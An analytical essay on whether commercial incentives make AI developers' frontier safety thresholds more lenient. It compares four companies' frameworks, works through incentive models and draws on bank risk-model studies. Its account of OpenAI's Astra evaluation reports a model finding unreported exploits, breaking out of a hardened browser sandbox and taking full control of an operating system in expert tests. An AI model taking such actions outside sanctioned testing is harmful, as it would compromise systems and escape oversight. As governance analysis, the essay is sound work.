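# Does commercial value make AI safety thresholds more lenient?

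## How safety thresholds work and who sets them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds one. Four of the best-known developers have one: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its laboratory Google DeepMind applies, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The practice began in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

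Developers set their own safety thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but lets them define the thresholds in it. The same company therefore sets the threshold, tests the model, judges the result and earns the revenue from selling the model. Critics worry that thresholds will be looser for the capabilities that customers pay for (coding, autonomous agents, cyber security, the automation of AI research itself) than for biological weapons, where caution costs a developer little. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of pressure, writing that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

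### From a test result to a release decision

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability level, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before continuing. For example, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic paired each capability level with a set of protections in the first version of its policy and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level.

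OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates the whole process. OpenAI already had a rule with two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cyber security, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

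In early August OpenAI ran internal tests on Astra and asked experts for their assessment, but the results were inconclusive. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

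OpenAI reported the results of further tests on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because that score might have come from seeing the flaws in training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

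OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse more requests and added monitoring that stops unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon. The most advanced cyber features would go first to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also describes. OpenAI had said in August that it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra, but the company itself judged the safeguards and decided to release the model.

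### Six points of discretion

A developer can use its own judgement at six points in this process. None of the examples below is evidence of bad faith, and some discretion is unavoidable because the tests are still new.

1. Which risk categories to include. Meta admits a risk only if it passes four criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the outcome; the outcome must be catastrophic; nobody could bring it about today without general-purpose AI; and its effects must be immediate or beyond repair. A disaster that unfolds gradually can fail the last criterion, in which case Meta deals with it outside the framework.

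2. How to word the threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Had Anthropic written "half" where it wrote the equivalent of "all", a weaker model would trigger the rule.

3. Which tests to run. Meta states that it has no fixed set of evaluations and picks them to suit the model and the latest research. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of OpenAI's 2025 revision remarks that the framework has next to nothing about tests, so that a reader has to look for them in system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

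4. How to judge an unclear result. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. It admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as an extra precaution. With Astra, OpenAI let a similar doubt count towards the threshold.

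5. What safeguards follow. For a model at its Critical level, Meta promises to guard the weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) against theft and tampering as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Another developer could leave out the second condition.

6. When to revise the text. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026; the May 2026 version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In August OpenAI was rewriting its own framework while it was still assessing Astra, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.

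Most of the people who exercise this discretion are senior company officials. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, and either can approve its deployment.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much of the same risk anyway. The board also approves changes to the policy. Anthropic uses outside reviewers when the trust asks for them,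 or when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has cut important material from the public version of its risk report. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their opinions, but they have no veto.

### What each developer tracks

The choice of categories is the easiest of the six to inspect, if one reads the current documents. METR's December 2025 survey describes versions that Anthropic and Meta have since replaced. It still lists cyber operations among the threats Anthropic covers, and it lists only cyber security and chemical and biological risks for Meta.

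| Risk category | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | Meta (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Yes, together with radiological and nuclear | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a route to loss of control |
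| Misalignment or loss of control | No separate category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" means different things in different columns. OpenAI makes its safeguards a condition of release. Anthropic lists its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside its own plans, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Google has added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to catch significant risks before a model reaches the critical levels. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as machine learning research and misalignment, but so far not cyber attack or manipulation.

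A "no" also needs to be read carefully, because OpenAI covers manipulation and loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

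### Lenient and strict thresholds

Whether a developer tracks a category says little about how much danger it accepts there. A threshold is lenient if it lets more expected harm build up before safeguards become compulsory, and strict if it lets less build up. For misuse by people, a rough formula is

H = n × u × D

where n is the number of attempts in a year, u is the uplift (here, how much a model just below the threshold adds to each attempt's chance of success) and D is the damage that a success would do. The larger H is, the more lenient the threshold.

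None of these quantities is visible in a threshold's wording, as OpenAI's Critical definitions for biology and cyber security show. In biology, as METR quotes it, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can take a regulated or novel biological threat through the full cycle of engineering or synthesis without human intervention. In cyber security, the first route to Critical requires zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened systems. The cyber definition looks like the higher bar because it requires many exploits, while the biological one requires only a single threat. It may not be more lenient, though, because one engineered pathogen might do more damage than a long list of browser exploits. If so, a developer that wanted equal expected harm in both categories would have to set the biological bar lower.

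Some invented figures make the point. Suppose five groups a year try to build a biological weapon, a model just below the threshold adds one in a thousand to each group's chance of success, and a success would do $1 trillion of damage. Then H is $5 billion a year. Suppose also that criminals attempt 10,000 serious intrusions a year, the model adds five percentage points to the chance of each, and a success does $10 million of damage. H is again $5 billion, and the two thresholds are equally strict. Now let the number of groups be fifty. The biological threshold has become ten times as lenient as the cyber one, though nobody has touched a word of either. (Nobody knows the true number of such groups with any confidence, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

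Thresholds also differ in their baselines. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns the help that a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's Critical definition in cyber security has no baseline and describes only what the model can do. An old baseline makes a threshold stricter as public tools improve, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere may still be a large step up from 2021.

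One developer, Google DeepMind, has come close to defining a threshold by expected harm. The September 2025 version of its framework set the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". But the definition gives no number that could be compared with one for cyber attack.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

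The suspicion about commercial value bundles together three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before it.

Thresholds are unequal if developers tolerate more expected harm in some categories than in others. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is relevant evidence, but showing inequality would also require an estimate of how much catastrophic harm a model can do through cyber attack before another of Anthropic's rules applies.

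The correlation claim is that thresholds are more lenient where revenue is higher. It could be false even if thresholds differ widely, since the differences might reflect other factors, such as the difficulty of testing or the preferences of whoever drafted the document. The claim is also hard to establish statistically, because four developers and five categories give at most twenty cases, and those cases are not independent. For example, Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of the discussion that informed its own.

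The causal claim is that a developer set, read or revised a threshold leniently because safeguards would have reduced its revenue or slowed its own work. Even a perfect correlation between commercial value and leniency would not prove this. Finding flaws in software helps the defenders who repair them as well as attackers, so a developer that cared only about the public benefit might accept more risk there than in biology, and that capability would also be the one its customers pay for. Proving causation would require showing that the same company would have chosen a stricter threshold if the capability had earned it less. Published frameworks seldom contain such direct evidence. Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" is a rare open mention of cost, but it concerns how well Meta will protect a model that has already reached the Critical level and is not evidence of why Meta set that level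 where it did.

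## The view that revenue loosens thresholds

The economic argument for a causal link between revenue and looser thresholds is that a developer pays for safeguards itself, while other people suffer most of the harm that safeguards would prevent. A company that counted only its own gains and losses would therefore accept more danger than if it had to pay for all the damage, and it would accept the most danger where safeguards cost it the most.

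### A model of the incentive

Suppose a developer earns revenue R a year from a capability. Safeguards would cost it a share s of that revenue, because some customers leave, filters block some legitimate requests and some releases come late. Without safeguards the capability causes expected harm H a year. The developer bears a share k of that harm through lawsuits, lost business and new regulation. If safeguards would prevent all of the harm, the developer gains by postponing them as long as

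R × s > k × H

It therefore tolerates yearly harm up to

H = R × s / k

This is the leniency of its threshold, expressed in dollars. The figures in the table are invented and only show how the formula works.

| | Coding and cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue (R) | $20 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Share of revenue that safeguards cost (s) | 5% | 20% |
| Yearly cost of safeguards (R × s) | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
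| Share of the harm that the developer bears (k) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yearly harm tolerated (R × s / k) | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Because the thresholds depend only on the absolute cost of safeguards, the cyber threshold is ten times as lenient as the biological one, even though safeguards take four times as large a share of revenue in biology.

High revenue alone therefore doesn't predict a lenient threshold. Suppose the developer found a way to protect its coding business for 0.5% of revenue, perhaps by checking the identity of the few customers who want attack tools. The cost would fall to $0.1 billion, and the two thresholds would be equally strict. If the view is right, thresholds will be more lenient where safeguards cost more, and they will become stricter when safeguards get cheaper.

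The model simplifies a good deal. Real safeguards prevent only part of the harm, and if they prevent half of it, the developer gets half the benefit from them and tolerates twice as much harm before it acts. For automated AI research, R is mostly the value to the developer of doing its own work faster, rather than revenue from customers. The model also leaves out what customers gain from the capability, which a government would have to count. The main reply to this view starts from that omission.

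### How much of the harm a developer bears

The table uses the same k for both categories, which is convenient but probably wrong, partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion contributes to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, even if a court holds it responsible for everything. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the limit is a hundredth. The company therefore pays a smaller share of the damage in larger disasters, which should make thresholds more lenient for the worst risks, including engineered pandemics.

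Most cyber attacks do much less damage than that, and a large developer could afford to compensate the victims. But the victims would have to show that its model had helped the attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline for cyber damage from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put it at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $10 billion of tolerated harm in the table is 2% of the central estimate. An increase of that size is well within the uncertainty, so nobody could attribute it to a particular developer from the totals. For ordinary cybercrime, then, k may be close to zero unless investigators recover the attacker's conversations with the model.

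Stigma raises k, probably more for biological weapons than for anything else. Suppose a biological attack largely fails and does $1 billion of damage, but customers and regulators then turn against the developer and cost it $20 billion. The developer loses 20 times the damage, so k is 20, and a purely selfish company would take great care to prevent the attack.

With the costs in the table, the cyber threshold is more lenient unless k is more than ten times as high for cyber as for biology. If k were 0.5 for cyber and 0.02 for biology, the developer would tolerate $2 billion of harm in cyber and $5 billion in biology, so the biology threshold would be more lenient. Legal liability and stigma are hard to quantify, so the model can show that the incentive exists but not how large it is or even, for certain, its direction.

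### Pressure without bad faith

Commercial pressure can lead people who sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe to end up with a lenient threshold, even if nobody at the developer deliberately weighs revenue against risk. This is partly because tests of dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous. People who hope for a particular answer tend to look for flaws in the evidence against it and accept the evidence for it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

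In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic alleges something like this, saying that AI companies used to deny that their models had dangerous capabilities even though their own test reports didn't support the denial for biology. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later accepted that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists to make biological weapons. The example fits poorly with the category-by-category version of the view, because developers are supposed to be cautious about biology and, if the critic is right, they read unclear results in their own favour there too.

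Developers cannot ethically test whether their models could produce a working biological weapon from beginning to end, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of knowledge, planning or single steps in the process. Each of these leaves room for doubt. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this creates an "asymmetrical burden of evidence" for declaring a threshold crossed.

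The burden of proof can matter more than the tests themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a harmless one. If the developer declares the threshold crossed only when all five tests flag the model, it will catch a dangerous model 33% of the time. If a single flag is enough, it will catch a dangerous model more than 99.9% of the time, but it will also put safeguards on 41% of harmless models. An honest person could defend either rule. But a false alarm costs far more in a $20 billion business than in a $0.5 billion one, which is a reason to expect the larger business to require all five flags and the smaller one to act on a single flag.

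Developers do sometimes require proof that a model is below a threshold. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a survey of developers' policies in 2025, Anthropic treated a model as above a threshold if it couldn't prove that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards for this reason. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in cyber security, where we would expect the opposite if the view were right. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 fits the view better, because the company treated the model as below the threshold for automated AI research despite a similar doubt.

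Daily contact with customers may also bias a company's judgement. If a filter blocks a security firm during a legitimate test, the firm will complain within hours, and the account manager will know what the contract is worth. The victims of an attack rarely find out that the attacker used an AI model, and the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't complain at all. Staff therefore hear far more about the safeguards' drawbacks than about the harm they prevent. The effect should be strongest where a capability has the most paying users. This is a guess rather than a measured effect, although economists have found something similar in banks.

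### Who holds the view

Few people have argued in print that particular categories have looser thresholds because they earn more money. Published critics tend to either allege a general commercial motive or object to particular thresholds without alleging a motive.

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, does allege a motive in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It was criticizing the first version of Meta's framework, under which a model reached a threshold only if it had all of the capabilities needed to carry out a threat and would "uniquely" enable it. A model that helped with one important step would not count. This is the demanding rule from the example of the five tests, written into the threshold itself. The group warned that developers will be tempted to rush products out "when profit and prestige are beckoning", and concluded that the United States needs binding, independent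 evaluations. It objects to Meta's definitions as a whole and doesn't claim that Meta was looser about one kind of danger than another.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic of OpenAI's 2025 revision comes closer to this view. The critic finds that every precaution in the revised framework makes good business sense, and sees no sign of OpenAI thinking "this is bad business but we are doing it anyway". The critic also worries that OpenAI has not bound itself to resist "future pressure to release".

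The same critic thinks that OpenAI strengthened its biological thresholds, wonders whether the High level in cyber security is too high, and calls the Critical level for AI self-improvement "super high". The critic also objects to the baseline for self-improvement, which measures a model's help to OpenAI's researchers against what they could do in 2024. With the 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses for biology, its models would already have been close to the threshold. The revenue view predicts this order, from strictest in biology to most lenient in self-improvement, but the critic doesn't connect it with revenue. The critic points out that ordinary business reasons would stop a company from selling a superhuman AI researcher to its competitors. For that capability, commercial interest would favour restricting outside access while using the model freely inside the company.

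Other critics of the same revision rank the categories differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is most concerned about cyber security, because a model must automate attacks to reach the High level, and it might give human attackers an enormous boost before then. But the paper does not consider the High level for self-improvement too high, and it supports OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion as a category. It also accuses OpenAI of abandoning its promises "whenever convenient", which covers much more than revenue.

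That analysis also contains evidence against the category-by-category version. Of OpenAI's three categories, cyber security appeared to require the most safeguards at the High level: protection of the weights, measures against misuse, and measures against a model that escapes human control. Biology required only the first two, and self-improvement only protection of the weights. If OpenAI had wanted to be lenient with cyber security, its most lucrative category, it would probably have required fewer safeguards there. But a company could accept a long list more easily if it expected not to reach the threshold for a long time.

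Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, drew a similar mixture of complaints. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* describes six of the framework's seven thresholds as high. Those six covered autonomy, biology, cyber security and machine learning research, so the complaint was about nearly all of the thresholds, not the profitable ones in particular. A commenter on the article came nearest to the category-by-category view. The commenter didn't expect any developer to "resist the temptation to internally deploy" models that can do AI research or persuade people on their own, partly because competitive pressure to deploy them would be intense.

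Another participant agreed with the prediction but not with the worry behind it, arguing that developers can reduce most of the risk by using such models with countermeasures. A senior member of DeepMind's staff also responded to the article, explaining that the company wanted to try out its framework while the science was young. He was glad that its leadership thought carefully about which commitments it was willing to make. Such care is what one would expect from a company that intends to keep its promises, though a critic could read it as reluctance.

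Anterola and colleagues describe a commercial pressure that doesn't depend on any one company's motives. They argue that developers have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others face pressure to match it. In the model above, this raises s, since customers who dislike safeguards can go to a competitor that has none. Again, Anterola and colleagues do not argue that the pressure is greater in the lucrative categories.

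Few people have made the specific accusation, probably partly because it's hard to support. Developers don't publish how much harm they tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the frameworks against a list of criteria, gives one developer 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers and 0% for consulting the public or regulators about what that tolerance should be.

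### Evidence from banks

Banks provide much better data on what happens when a company measures its own risk and a high result costs it money. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which is expensive but absorbs losses first. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks can use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. Deposit insurance and government rescues cover some of the losses when banks fail, so banks bear only part of the harm and k is below 1, as it is for AI developers.

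Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that adopted the new method made about half of the loans. These banks had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, the same bank's own estimate of a borrower's chance of default determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Since many firms borrowed from more than one bank, the authors could compare two estimates for the same firm in the same year.

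Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement than when they did not. The lower estimates reduced the capital that banks needed for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%. Yet the loans with lower estimates lost at least as much money, and the banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that somebody at the bank knew about the risk. The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest. Banks estimated that these had an average chance of default of 0.06% a year, but the actual rate was 0.53%. If regulators had used actual defaults instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

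The bias was also larger where banks had more to gain from it, as in banks that were short of capital and banks that earned more of their income from lending. It was larger, too, where the rules left more of the calculation to the bank. The largest of these banks, however, under-reported less.

Fraud was probably not the main cause. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new method, its estimate for that borrower didn't change significantly. But new loans made in the year after the reform performed worse, relative to their estimates, than those made in the year before. The authors compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They suggest that bank staff may have left unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's management, out of their estimates. Something similar might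 happen at an AI developer if an engineer's unease about a model never reaches the formal risk assessment.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines trading instead of lending. Banks report their value-at-risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed its value-at-risk an average of 0.63 times a quarter. The study uses 497 quarterly reports by large American, Canadian and European institutions from 2002 to 2013.

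The average was 0.54, which appears consistent with honest reporting, but the rate changed greatly over time. Banks exceeded their figures 0.09 times a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 times from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis. Market turmoil explains part of the jump. But the authors also found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter, even after allowing for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. The effect was stronger in banks where trading made up more of the business.

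They then used a threshold in the rules to separate incentives from bad modelling. A bank that exceeds its figure five times in a year moves into a group that faces closer supervision and can face higher capital requirements. Banks just below that line have a strong reason to be careful, while banks just above it have less reason because they have already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the line went on to exceed their figures almost five times as often as banks just below it. The quality of a bank's modelling is unlikely to change suddenly at that point, so incentives are the better explanation.

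*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the default risk that American and foreign banks each estimated for the same borrower when they lent jointly. The sample covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and across a whole portfolio the gap between banks reached one percentage point in the estimated chance of default. Plosser and Santos write that a gap this large could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33%. The figure depends on the version of the study. Slides with the same title put the possible reduction in risk-weighted assets at up to 20%. The main result also appears in the published paper, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

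Plosser and Santos tested whether this result has an innocent explanation, that banks with little capital are bolder and honestly see less risk. The pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude. It was stronger for borrowers about whom outsiders know little, where a biased estimate is harder to detect. The risk estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This is hard to explain by attitude alone, because a bold bank would presumably set its prices by its own optimistic estimates.

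### How far the comparison carries over

The studies show that banks tend to estimate their own risk in ways that save them money, and that this can happen even under supervision. German supervisors approved each model before a bank could use it, and banks had to validate their models every year. AI developers mostly face no such check on their risk estimates. They also have more discretion than banks, because they choose the thresholds as well as measuring against them, while a bank can only influence the number that goes into a formula that regulators wrote.

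For the same reason, the studies support only part of the causal claim, namely that commercial pressure affects how a company reads its test results. Banks can't word or revise the thresholds, so the studies don't show that commercial pressure affects how a company does so.

Behn and colleagues compared banks with one another and found more bias in those that depended more on lending. The equivalent would be that a developer that depends on revenue from its coding products judges cyber risk more leniently than a developer that doesn't. Their main result was that the same bank produced lower estimates for loans where a high estimate would have cost it money than for loans where it wouldn't. This is closer to the view that a single developer might judge two kinds of danger by different standards.

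The greatest difference between banks and AI developers is that bank losses are frequent and visible. Suppose a bank claims a 1% chance each day of exceeding its value-at-risk figure, but the true chance is 2%. In a normal year it will exceed the figure about five times instead of two or three, enough to bring in closer supervision. Now suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the developer is right and 99.0% if it is wrong. Outsiders and the developer would learn almost nothing about the true risk from ten such years, so even an honest mistake could last indefinitely.

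Cyber attacks are common, and investigators can sometimes establish which tools the attackers used. In principle, outsiders could therefore check a developer's estimates of ordinary cyber harm against a record of incidents, which they can't do for engineered pandemics. A developer that feared being caught underestimating harm might then be more careful about cyber attacks, the lucrative category, than about pandemics. The revenue view predicts the opposite.

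Penalties are also less useful when events are rare. Colliard, an economist at the European Central Bank, argued that penalising banks with low risk estimates can prevent banks from choosing their risk models strategically. But a regulator usually can't tell whom to penalise until losses occur, and after an AI catastrophe the developer might have no money left to pay.

There are also reasons to expect less bias in AI than in banking. A developer makes only a handful of decisions about thresholds each year, and journalists, competitors and former employees examine them, whereas a bank makes thousands of small estimates that no outsider will read. Some developers also bring in outside testers. But the bank evidence suggests that a good record in easy times is not very reassuring. From 2002 to 2006, banks exceeded their value-at-risk figures much less often than they had predicted, so their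 estimates looked too cautious. The bias appeared when banks were short of capital. The comparable test for an AI developer would be a threshold that its best-selling model reaches just as a competitor is about to release a better one.

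## The replies that benefits justify looser thresholds and that caution pays

People who doubt that revenue makes thresholds more lenient give two different reasons. Some accept that useful capabilities get looser thresholds and think they should, because greater benefits justify greater risk. Others doubt that leniency is profitable. They expect customers, courts and regulators to punish careless developers, so they think commercial pressure would make thresholds stricter.

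### Starr's attempt to measure acceptable risk

The argument from benefits is much older than AI safety frameworks. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to work out how much risk Americans accept from technologies such as cars, aircraft and electric power. He assumed that national accident records show what society has decided to tolerate, and he compared those risks with his own estimates of the benefits.

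*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarises Starr's finding that accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people put up with about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also found that people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from dangers they had no say in.

Otway and Cohen then repeated the calculations with Starr's data, and the third-power relationship mostly disappeared. It had rested partly on accident rates in mining, which rose with about the cube of miners' wages. But a miner earns most of his wage for the work and only a little for the danger. When they subtracted $2 an hour for the work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and a power of six for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted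 risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones.

The power of six is based on only three data points, and one of them depends heavily on how electricity is valued. Starr valued it at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen show that another method gives about $100. They conclude that a simple formula is unlikely to hold, although they have no doubt that perceived benefits and perceived costs are somehow related.

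A more basic problem is that people may live with a risk without finding it acceptable. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members saw little systematic relationship between the benefits and the current risks, and they thought most of the current risks were too high. But the level of risk they said they would accept rose with the benefits.

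So the survey supports Starr's principle but undermines his method, though its sample was small and unrepresentative. For AI, this suggests that the public might well accept more danger from a more useful capability, but that we can't learn how much from the thresholds developers have already set.

Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks is a problem for anyone who uses his work to defend a loose cyber threshold. A software company chooses to use a coding agent, but a hospital doesn't choose to have an attacker shut down its network with the same model. By Starr's reckoning, the hospital should get far more protection. Otway and Cohen considered the factor of 1,000 speculative, but they agreed that personal control over a risk matters to people.

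### How developers make the argument

In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) promised to "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release models below its critical threshold. At the critical threshold, benefits didn't count, and Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk.

This gave benefits less influence than it seems to. Meta would not release a model at the High level, just below critical, until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Benefits could therefore affect a release mainly by influencing whether Meta judged a model High or moderate, which depended on whether it gave "significant uplift" to an attacker. Meta admitted that it had no definitive way to measure uplift and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers, who would also know what the model was worth.

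Meta also acknowledged that benefits are hard to measure, because even when it can put a dollar value on revenue or productivity, people have to judge how much those gains matter to society. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, lists innovation, economic competition and American technological leadership among the benefits. These may be real public goods, but Meta, which assesses the benefits, would also profit from them.

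In the current version, from April 2026, Meta kept the section on assessing benefits but dropped the sentence about models below the critical threshold. The section applies equally to all of Meta's risk categories, so its wording doesn't favour the profitable ones.

Cyber security offers a better argument for looser thresholds than general appeals to benefits do. The law review article *Food Safety Decisions* separates two reasons to accept a risky product. In the easy case, the product removes more danger than it creates. In the hard case, it has benefits of another kind, such as cheaper power, and somebody has to weigh them against people's health. Developers who point to defensive uses are claiming that cyber capabilities belong to the easy case. Meta adds that capable models could take over much of the work of sorting through security alerts.

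The previous section gave a central estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly damage from cyber attacks. If a model helped attackers do 2% more damage and helped defenders prevent 3%, it would cause $10 billion of harm a year and avert $15 billion. The net benefit would be $5 billion even without counting revenue, so a lenient threshold would need no commercial explanation.

The net benefit could be different in the first few months, because defenders have to write, test and install a fix, while attackers can use a flaw at once. But a developer doesn't have to give both sides the model at the same time. Meta says it would consider giving defenders, such as major software providers and open-source projects, special access to a model with dangerous cyber skills. If that works, society gets most of the $15 billion benefit and avoids most of the $10 billion in harm. A capability's value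 to defenders is therefore a better argument for selective access than for a loose threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, applies the argument to the overall pace of development. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

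Developers can also appeal to severity. Meta defended starting from catastrophic outcomes by saying this avoids overstating the risk from "the presence of a particular capability alone". Helping to make an epidemic weapon is plainly dangerous in a way that writing excellent code is not. Severity can therefore justify a higher bar for cyber skills, as with OpenAI's two Critical definitions. But expected harm already includes severity, so only the argument from benefits could justify accepting more expected harm in cyber security than in biology.

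### The same model from society's side

The incentive model in the previous section described a developer that counts only its own revenue and its own share of the harm. A benevolent planner, who wants the best result for everybody, would count what users lose from safeguards and would count all of the harm. If users gain b dollars for every dollar that the developer earns, and safeguards cost them the same share s of those gains, the planner postpones safeguards as long as

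(1 + b) × R × s > H

Suppose users gain twice what the developer earns, so b is 2 and the total benefit is three times revenue. The other figures are the same invented ones as before.

| | Coding and cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of safeguards to the developer | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Yearly cost of safeguards to users | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Yearly harm that the planner tolerates | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
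| Yearly harm that the developer tolerates (k = 0.1) | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The planner tolerates ten times as much harm in coding as in biology, the same ratio that the selfish developer chose. Thresholds can therefore be unequal, and follow revenue perfectly, without any bias between categories. But the developer accepts more than three times as much harm as it should in both categories.

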